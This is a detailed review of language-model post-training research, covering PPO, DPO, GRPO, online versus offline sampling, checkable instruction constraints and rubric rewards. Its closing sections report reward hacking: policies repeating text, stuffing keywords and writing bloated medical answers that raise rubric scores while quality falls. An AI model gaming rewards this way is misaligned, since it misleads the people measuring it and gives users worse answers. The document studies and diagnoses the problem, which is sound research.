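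PPO has a theoretical advantage because its reward model can be larger than the policy. But when the Tülu developers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy, scores improved on only some benchmarks, and not reliably. Extra reasoning prompts did not help reliably either. AlpacaFarm and GRUE had given reasons to expect a larger gain from a better reward, so the benchmarks may have missed some of the improvement.

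### Seventeen algorithms with equal budgets

Comparing only two methods doesn't show whether the winner was strong or the loser was weak. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms by their count, though their results table has 18 rows. They gave each algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings. They made more than 3,500 training runs with two-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, an open Google model.

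The tasks were Reddit summarization and the Anthropic dialogues. A judge model compared each trained model with the supervised one on 200 prompts. These are the win rates from the larger judge, which had seven billion parameters:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
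| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO beat supervised training but finished tenth of the 18 on summaries. Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO restricts the policy too much, because it both limits each step and penalizes distance from the reference model. Their best settings usually had low learning rates and weak KL penalties, which supports the idea that one restriction is enough. With a simple baseline, REINFORCE, which Ranzato and colleagues had used in 2015, did better than PPO.

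The ranking of the top methods is uncertain. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 65% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so two algorithms could differ by nine points by chance. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline are too close to separate, but PPO probably is worse on summaries. The judge was also only about 70% accurate. Random mistakes would pull the win rates towards 50% and make the methods look more alike, while systematic mistakes could favor one method over another.

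The abstract lists IPO among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms. IPO tied for second place on summaries, but on dialogue its win rate was 51%, hardly better than supervised training. The win rate for fine-tuning on the best samples also dropped ten points from summaries to dialogue. An algorithm's rank on summarization is therefore a poor predictor of how well it does on dialogue.

Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training, so DPO's strong result does not show that a fixed set of human comparisons is enough. Their experiment compared DPO's loss with PPO's when both had fresh samples, while Rafailov and colleagues had asked a different question. The result does suggest that PPO's machinery isn't what makes reinforcement learning useful.

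Some policies also got high rewards by repeating the same text. The researchers noticed this only when they compared the rewards with the win rates. One summary in the paper is almost entirely the fragment "increa" repeated.

### Rankings that change with model size

A larger problem is that most of these comparisons used a single size of model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same code and data for all of them.

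The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training used the correct worked solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of answers that the models had written themselves. The online reinforcement-learning methods were three versions of GRPO. These are the percentages of problems solved by the untrained model and after four kinds of training:

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
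|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, best version | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. It divides each response's log-probability by the response's length, so that longer responses don't automatically score lower, and requires the preferred response to score higher by a set margin. It performed worst among the offline methods at the three smaller model sizes and best at seven billion parameters.

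At 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of GRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9. Li explains that a model of this size can produce enough correct answers to learn from, which the smallest model often could not do. GRUE's small models had similar difficulty. But the two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at the same size, so the details of the algorithm mattered more than whether it was online. The best version took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.23 for SFT and 0.33 for DPO.

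SFT beat every offline preference method at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Imitation should do well in this setting because every training problem had a good worked solution, whereas human preferences rarely come with a correct answer to copy.

Much of the variation came from formatting. Li's main scoring rule accepted only answers in a set format, while a looser rule accepted the right number anywhere it could reasonably appear. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of the problems under the main rule and 62.9% under the looser one. Its score under the looser rule fell to 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. SFT and DPO made the model better at following the format but apparently reduced its ability to find the answer.

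The reversal at seven billion parameters is also uncertain. By the looser rule, DPO scored 85.0% there and SimPO 81.0%, so SimPO ranks first only under the stricter rule. A software error also made every supervised and offline run use the same order of training data, regardless of the random seed. Li corrected the error and repeated experiments at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at seven. At 1.5 billion, the correction alone lowered SimPO's score by almost five points and DPO's by two. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at seven billion is therefore too small to rely on, though SimPO clearly did much better there than at the smaller sizes.

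The largest models used LoRA, while the smaller ones had all their weights trained. Li compared the two approaches at three billion parameters and found little difference, so model size more likely explains SimPO's improvement.

Li also tested DPO and 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. No variant was significantly better than DPO. Because 19 comparisons give many chances for a lucky result, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. SimPO scored significantly lower than DPO, by 11.5 points.

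Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. The advice is sensible, but the estimate is too low. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so another variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about six points to count as significant. The experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. Li also kept each variant's published settings, which may suit some better than others.

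The choice of algorithm mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained on school mathematics with five different methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of problems, where GRPO dropped from first place to fourth. On three general reasoning tests, no method moved the average by more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's, so those tests could not show which algorithm is better in general.

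Li, the sole author, used one family of models, no human preferences and no online reinforcement learning above 1.5 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead at seven billion. Li also started from the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, which their developer, Alibaba, had already trained with DPO and GRPO, so even the model in the SFT row had learned from preferences before the experiment began. The study's strongest result is that a comparison at one size can mislead someone who plans to train a model of another size.

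### What developers chose

Open-model developers have often chosen DPO for preference training, mainly because it doesn't need the extra models and constant text generation that PPO does. Mistral used DPO in 2023, and Meta chose it for Llama 3 in 2024 after finding that PPO needed more compute at that scale and produced models that followed instructions less well. Spangher and colleagues say that PPO fell out of favor because it was complex and inefficient.

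These reasons are consistent with the small advantage the Tülu developers found for PPO. A gain of about one point may not justify the extra work, especially if better data would produce a larger gain. Meta also preferred DPO on quality, even though it had plenty of computing power.

Reinforcement learning has remained popular where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes GRPO as particularly common for reasoning tasks, but adds that developers can tune many of these algorithms for a given task. Some developers use both kinds of training. For Qwen 2.5 in 2024, Alibaba used DPO on a fixed dataset and then GRPO on new samples.

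## Training on fresh samples or on a fixed dataset

When PPO beats ordinary DPO, the reason could be its loss or the new answers it generates throughout training. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the loss the same and changing where the answers come from.

Iterative and online DPO train a model on fresh samples. In iterative DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate preference model chooses the best and the worst, and the model trains on those pairs before writing the next set. Online DPO generates and labels new answers at every update. Both use the ordinary DPO loss.

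Zhao and colleagues call a text on-policy if the current model wrote it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the model. A fixed dataset can therefore start out on-policy and become off-policy as training changes the model.

### The same loss with different answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO to train some policies on fresh samples and others on a fixed dataset. IPO computes the same two log-ratios as DPO for each pair of answers and pushes the difference between them towards a fixed target.

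The researchers borrowed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human judge and relabeled four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline policies trained directly on those labels. For the online policies, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels and then used it to judge pairs of new answers, so both kinds of training depended on the same original comparisons.

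At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline policies. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Poor tuning of the offline policies probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for offline training, and up to five times as many steps, but only one configuration for online training.

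One possible reason was **coverage**. An online policy sees answers from every stage of its own training, which could be more varied than those in a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues tested this by training an offline policy on all the labelled pairs from an online run, in random order. It did barely better than a policy trained on the ordinary dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online policy. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so the order mattered a great deal, although a little shuffling did no harm.

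They also tested whether the fixed dataset's answers were too poor. They built a new dataset from pairs of answers generated by the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline training on these better answers produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model, so similarity to the policy's own output seems to have mattered more than quality.

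The offline policies learned the ranking task they were trained on, ordering 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while the online policies did no better than chance. But the online policies wrote better answers, and among offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. Training also lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset, most sharply for offline policies. A policy can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further.

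That suggested the loss might be the cause, so the researchers tried plain supervised training on the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on two of the three datasets, but not on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, offline training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. Coverage may therefore be enough when a model only imitates good answers, but the order of the data may matter more when it also learns from bad ones.

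The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Larger policies made better use of the shuffled online data on two of three datasets, which again points to coverage. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning is a "fundamental necessity" for alignment. That claim is too strong, because the experiments had one clear exception and no human ratings of the finished policies. But the shuffling test is good evidence that training on a fixed dataset can work less well than training on the same data in the order it was generated.

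### Good answers the model rarely writes

The benefit of fresh samples should depend on how much the model has to change. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards based only on answer length so they could measure the true reward exactly.

In one task, shorter answers scored higher, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. PPO did better with small, frequently refreshed batches than with large batches that became stale. In another task, the best length was 203, the dataset average. The starting model already wrote many answers near that length, and refreshing the samples more often made little difference.

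Real preferences may be closer to the first task, since people often prefer longer answers than the starting model tends to write. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm data and found that fresher samples led to higher scores from a gold reward model. This held for REINFORCE and for supervised training that weights the model's own answers by their reward, so the benefit did not require a policy gradient.

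Fresh samples help most when good answers are uncommon but the model still writes some. If it hardly ever writes one, PPO has almost nothing to reinforce, as the CommonGen results showed.

Tajwar and colleagues also separated fresh sampling from lowering the probability of bad answers, which they call a negative gradient. The two can occur independently:

| Source of answers | Also lowers bad answers | Only raises good answers |
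|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | PPO, REINFORCE, online DPO | Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
| Fixed dataset | DPO, IPO | Fine-tuning on preferred answers |

Methods with either feature generally did better than fine-tuning on preferred answers, and combining the two features helped further. A supervised loss pushes up the probability of every good answer in the data. A method that also lowers the probability of bad answers can shift probability faster and concentrate it on a few good ones. This may be why binary FeedME, which only continues supervised training on preferred answers, did badly in AlpacaFarm.

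With a fixed dataset, lowering the probability of bad answers can raise the probability of answers nobody has judged, as the earlier DPO experiments showed. Suppose a model gives a good answer a probability of 0.01, a bad one 0.30, and all other answers a total of 0.69. If training halves the bad answer's weight and then rescales everything to sum to one, the probabilities become 0.012, 0.176 and 0.812. Nearly all the probability taken from the bad answer goes to the other answers, which may be good or terrible. A real network would not spread it in exactly these proportions, but the problem is the same. Training on fresh samples can correct a bad shift because a reward model scores what the policy now writes, a check that a fixed dataset lacks.

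### How fresh the samples need to be

Generating new answers at every update takes a lot of compute. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often it is necessary. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers generated by a second copy, and varied how often they updated the second copy to match the first.

They trained the models separately for mathematics and chat. A program checked the mathematical answers, while an existing reward model scored the chat answers. DPO then trained on a correct and an incorrect answer, or on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. The results below are the percentages of mathematics problems solved and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

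| Training | Writing copy updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

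For mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step. For chat, refreshing every 10 steps came within two points of fully online DPO. These results agree with the finding that light shuffling was harmless, and with an experiment by Tajwar and colleagues in which PPO could make eight updates on each sample without losing quality. Semi-online training is also more efficient, because computers can generate many answers in parallel between updates.

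The comparison with GRPO separates the effect of sampling from the effect of the objective. Online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it by eight points on chat, so the policy gradient had no visible advantage when both methods used fresh samples. Offline DPO, which used the same loss and reward function as online DPO, did much worse than either online method.

The chat gain may be smaller than it looks. An 83% win rate means that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, usually preferred the eight-billion-parameter model's answers to its own, and Lanchantin and colleagues did not check whether people agreed. The reward model was also trained on preference data from outside the experiment. Online and offline DPO both used this reward model, so the outside data doesn't explain the difference between them, but it does mean the experiment doesn't show what fresh samples add when all the feedback comes from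 one fixed set of comparisons.

### Why a longer route could work better

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that online training should have no advantage in that situation. Their argument has four premises:

1. Online and offline training begin with the same human comparisons.
2. A reward model fitted to those comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data can lose information but cannot add any.
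3. Sampling new answers adds no information about preferences either, because the reward model labels them and nobody consults a person.
4. Researchers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so each can represent the same set of preferences.

Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, if the classes of rewards and policies match and optimization is perfect. A similar result holds for DPO with a reference model if the network can represent the best policy.

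Yet online training worked better when they trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both methods. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from offline DPO. After offline DPO, a round of online DPO also improved the policy more than a second offline pass over the human comparisons did.

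The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the online advantage. Both methods used the same regularization, so that could not account for the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed the results, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. The advantage also remained when all the original pairs came from the supervised model, so it did not depend on training the reward model on an unusually varied dataset.

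Their preferred explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than generating. In a maze, a judge only needs to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. A few examples might be enough to learn the judge's rule but not enough to learn many of the turns.

Similarly, in language, a reward model gives a finished summary one score, while a policy has to choose each word before the rest exists, so its probability for the first word must reflect the quality of everything that could follow. DPO trains the policy to make these choices directly from comparisons of finished texts. Online training can first learn a simple reward model, then use computation to find a policy that scores well under it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

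The argument doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. Under premise 4, the two networks can represent the same preferences, but they may not learn them equally well from limited data. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO policies. Reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well for best-of-n sampling as those the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries was relatively easy.

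### Cases where the advantage should disappear

If Swamy and colleagues' explanation is right, online training should have little advantage when generating is about as easy as judging. To test this, they limited summaries to two words, which leaves the policy very few choices. GPT-4o created and labeled the training pairs. Online DPO then improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

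Another test replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L scores. To judge ROUGE-L accurately, a model has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows the reference can write it, so judging is no easier than generating. Online DPO did not improve the score in this test. Another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

The prediction was correct in both cases, but other explanations are possible. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of the possible outputs and fresh samples add less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that has not learned the references will give poor feedback, and most theories would predict that online training against a poor reward model fails.

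Online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead at every dataset size Swamy and colleagues tried. According to the theory, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because a policy could learn every choice directly from enough comparisons. They infer that the full dataset is still far too small for that. They may be right, but since the gap stayed constant, the results don't show how much data it would take for the advantage to begin shrinking.

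### Copying the judge into an offline method

If the benefit comes from the separate reward model, an offline method might be able to use that model without generating new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026). They call a separate reward model an explicit preference model. A DPO policy contains an implicit one, because its log-ratios can also be used to rank answers.

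The researchers used a seven-billion-parameter gold model to relabel about 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, then trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The explicit preference model and the policy started from the same supervised model. When they generated between 2 and 16 new answers to a prompt, the explicit preference model was better than the policy at identifying the best and worst answers. It also estimated the gold model's preference probabilities more accurately.

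Their method, DP3O, passes those probabilities to the policy through preference distillation. Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain, so the target probability for the preferred answer is always 1. DP3O replaces it with

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the explicit model's estimate that the labeled winner really is preferable, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give the original label. If $\hat{p}$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.8. The policy then stops widening the gap between two nearly equal answers once its own preference reaches 80%, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing them apart.

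Zhang and colleagues also tested what happened when they flipped some of the training labels. These are average win rates against the supervised model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers, with the gold model as judge:

| Training | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

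Without flipped labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The abstract calls its performance "comparable" to iterative DPO, which is generous given that DP3O still trailed by almost five points. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, including the preference model, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO.

The policy did worse when the teacher's probabilities came from an implicit preference model instead of an explicit one. When the labels were clean, softening every label by the same fixed amount did worse than ordinary DPO. The policy therefore seems to have benefited from the explicit model's estimates of which comparisons were close, and not simply from less confident labels.

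The explicit model may not account for exactly half of the iterative advantage. Distillation may fail to transfer some of what that model learned, and the model's predictions may become more useful when combined with fresh samples. The test conditions also favored the explicit model, because the gold preferences followed the same formula it assumed.

The gains were smaller with larger models. When Mistral 7B trained on a standard preference dataset, DP3O scored 17.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 16.6% for an earlier method that distills reward scores instead of probabilities. DP3O therefore led the strongest baseline by one point, not by the 2.5 points the paper reports, which is its lead over DPO.

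### Which explanations are compatible

If judging is easier to learn than generating, a separate, explicit preference model should judge better than the implicit one in a policy trained on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues found that it did, as did Zhang and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels, the implicit model could memorize them but the explicit model could not, which is consistent with the explicit model favoring simpler rules. An offline policy can then benefit from the explicit model's probabilities.

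But a better judge cannot explain the whole advantage of online training. In the shuffling experiment, the offline policies received labels from the same preference model as the online policies and still did worse on most datasets. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO also used the same reward function as the online version. In both experiments, the offline policy learned from a separate judge's verdicts, but those verdicts did not cover the answers it was currently most likely to write.

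The accuracy of the feedback therefore seems to depend on the explicit preference model, while fresh sampling applies that feedback to the policy's current answers. This also fits the evidence on negative gradients, since lowering a bad answer's probability is most useful when the policy would otherwise generate it, and new samples show which answers replace it.

Swamy and colleagues are right that sampling creates no new information about human preferences, but it may still help a limited training run make better use of the information available. Their test with extra prompts provided more fresh samples but did not compare fresh samples with stale ones, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

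The explanations are compatible unless one of them is supposed to account for everything. The value of fresh samples depends on the judge. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO did far worse than offline DPO because each round trained the policy on more of a bad judge's choices. Frequent sampling is also not always worth the compute. The length experiments suggest that a fixed dataset may be enough when good answers are already common. This could also explain the exception on Chatbot Arena, though Tang and colleagues did not measure how common good answers were there.

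## Checkable instructions and rubrics as rewards

Fresh samples help only if the judge scoring them is reliable, and an overall verdict on an answer can easily be wrong. Newer benchmarks split what a user wants into smaller requirements and check each one, with a program where possible and a language model otherwise. Researchers can then use the same checks as rewards.

### Instructions that a program can check

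IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, adds constraints such as a minimum length or a required word to ordinary requests. It has 25 kinds of constraint. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it has over 500 prompts. A short Python function checks each constraint, so scoring doesn't require a judge.

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint and that the skill did not carry over well to other kinds. They built IFBench, which tests 58 new kinds with 300 prompts based on real chat requests. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

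One IFBench constraint is "Include exactly {N} numbers in the response." A simple checker for it takes one line of Python:

`len(re.findall(r"\d+", response)) == N`

This finds every run of digits and compares the number of runs with N. If N is 3, "The 9 o'clock train makes 4 stops and costs 20 euros" passes. The same line counts "3.5" as two numbers and "three" as none, so even an objective check depends on small decisions by the programmer.

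For training, Pyatkin and colleagues added up to six constraints to a prompt and rewarded the model for each one it satisfied. They also compared GRPO with DPO, using the same prompts and checkers for both. DPO learned from pairs of answers by five other models, in which one answer met every constraint and the other broke at least one. These are the percentages for Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters:

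| Starting model | IFEval: DPO | IFEval: GRPO | IFBench: DPO | IFBench: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 76.9 | 85.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | 79.7 | 89.7 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on the familiar constraints, but by only 1 to 3 on the new ones. With 300 prompts, an IFBench score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the lead on new constraints could be due to chance.

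The comparison also gave GRPO fresh samples and DPO a fixed dataset, and online DPO had matched GRPO on mathematics when both used fresh samples. DPO's dataset also had few examples of the hardest combinations of constraints, because the best of the five other models met every constraint only 26% of the time, and just 2% of the fully correct answers were to prompts with five constraints. GRPO could practice on all the combinations. Pyatkin and colleagues did not test supervised training on the answers that passed, which would have shown whether the checkers were useful without reinforcement learning.

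*VerIF* (2025) gave some reason to expect reinforcement learning to work here. It found that models were over 20% more likely to satisfy an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt, so they already wrote some good answers that training could reinforce.

### Unseen constraints and worse answers

The strongest version of the training did carry over to new constraints. It used the IFEval constraints and 29 additional kinds, none of them in IFBench. Starting from the Tülu 3 model that had already had DPO, it raised IFEval from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for IFBench, but in its tables that score belongs to a Qwen model.)

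The new constraints were partly familiar, though, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed the additional training constraints to teach copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. Smaller changes could still lower performance. Models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for instance, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone.

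The same training made answers to ordinary requests worse, lowering the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example from the paper, the prompt is about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and it requires at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and certain keywords. The model's answer never mentions flowers and keeps repeating "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold.

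GPT-4.1 also rated how well the answers met each request with the constraint removed, and it gave higher ratings to the model from before the training. That test is a little unfair, because obeying an odd constraint, such as starting each word of a summary with the next letter of the alphabet, often makes an answer worse by any other standard. The AlpacaEval result is more worrying, since those prompts did not include the added constraints.

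The researchers tried to fix this with a second reward. An answer that earned a positive reward from the checkers gained another point if a general reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, and IFEval fell only to 86.1. IFBench dropped to 30, losing about three quarters of its earlier gain, though the researchers describe instruction following as slightly lower. Shorter training may explain part of that drop, because this run had 1,100 steps and the usual length seems to have been about 2,000.

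### Turning a rubric into a reward

A Python function can't check whether medical advice is sound, so researchers have a language model check such answers against a rubric. According to the rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can also help when a program could check the answer, by penalizing bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the main source of rubrics written by experts. Clinicians wrote its roughly 48,000 criteria, which cover 5,000 medical conversations. Hiring clinicians to do this for every training set would be expensive, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each question, the models received a reference answer and wrote 7.5 criteria on average.

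Each item has one of four labels, and the researchers chose a weight for each label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. They phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets item $j$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full deficit as 780 units (milliequivalents) but recommends only about 150, because correcting the deficit too quickly is dangerous. Here are four items adapted from its rubric, with the scores for an answer that does the calculation, calls the case severe, warns about correcting it too quickly, and then recommends all 780 units anyway:

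| Item | Label | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 units | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | Optional | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The dangerous answer gets 1.9 of 2.9 points, a reward of 0.66. That is almost twice the reward for a reply that just gave the correct dose, which would get 1.0 of 2.9 points, or 0.34.

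Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the items. They used it to compare several kinds of training on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, all starting from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge's score alone | 23.9% |
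| GRPO, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| GRPO, rubric written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Reinforcement learning with the best rubrics beat supervised training by 15.5 points. Rewards from a judge that saw the reference answer but had no rubric produced 11.3 of those points, so most of the gain did not require a rubric. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that judge, but the lead was only 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics did about as well as those written by clinicians, which helps developers who cannot afford to have experts write 48,000 criteria.

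HealthBench favors these methods, as GRUE favored PPO, because it also scores answers with rubrics and only the reinforcement-learning models were trained on rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the main evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids both problems. Rubric training scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than training on the judge's score alone, so at least some of the improvement was real.

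### Higher rubric scores without better answers

Several of the same researchers later tested how far such scores can be trusted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

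They measured how often the whole panel rejected items that a judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing an answer that gave only one of two required facts, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many. A better judge is therefore worth paying for, though it did not eliminate these mistakes.

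The rubrics were also flawed. After the model's medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred it to the original on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when comparing the answers without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubric items. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. The evidence is correlational, and the panel consisted of language models, which may share weaknesses with the judges. But the panel agreed with human experts on individual items about as well as the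 experts agreed with one another.

The researchers also developed a way to decide when to stop training without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. The training reward couldn't be used to decide when to stop because it kept rising almost to the end.

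*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on adding up the items. Its authors trained Qwen models on medical rubrics and graded them twice on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, agreed among physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right. A language model graded both:

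| Training, 4-billion-parameter model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the items, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the decline in appropriateness.

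The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the original model's answers and rescored them. Naming another rubric item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

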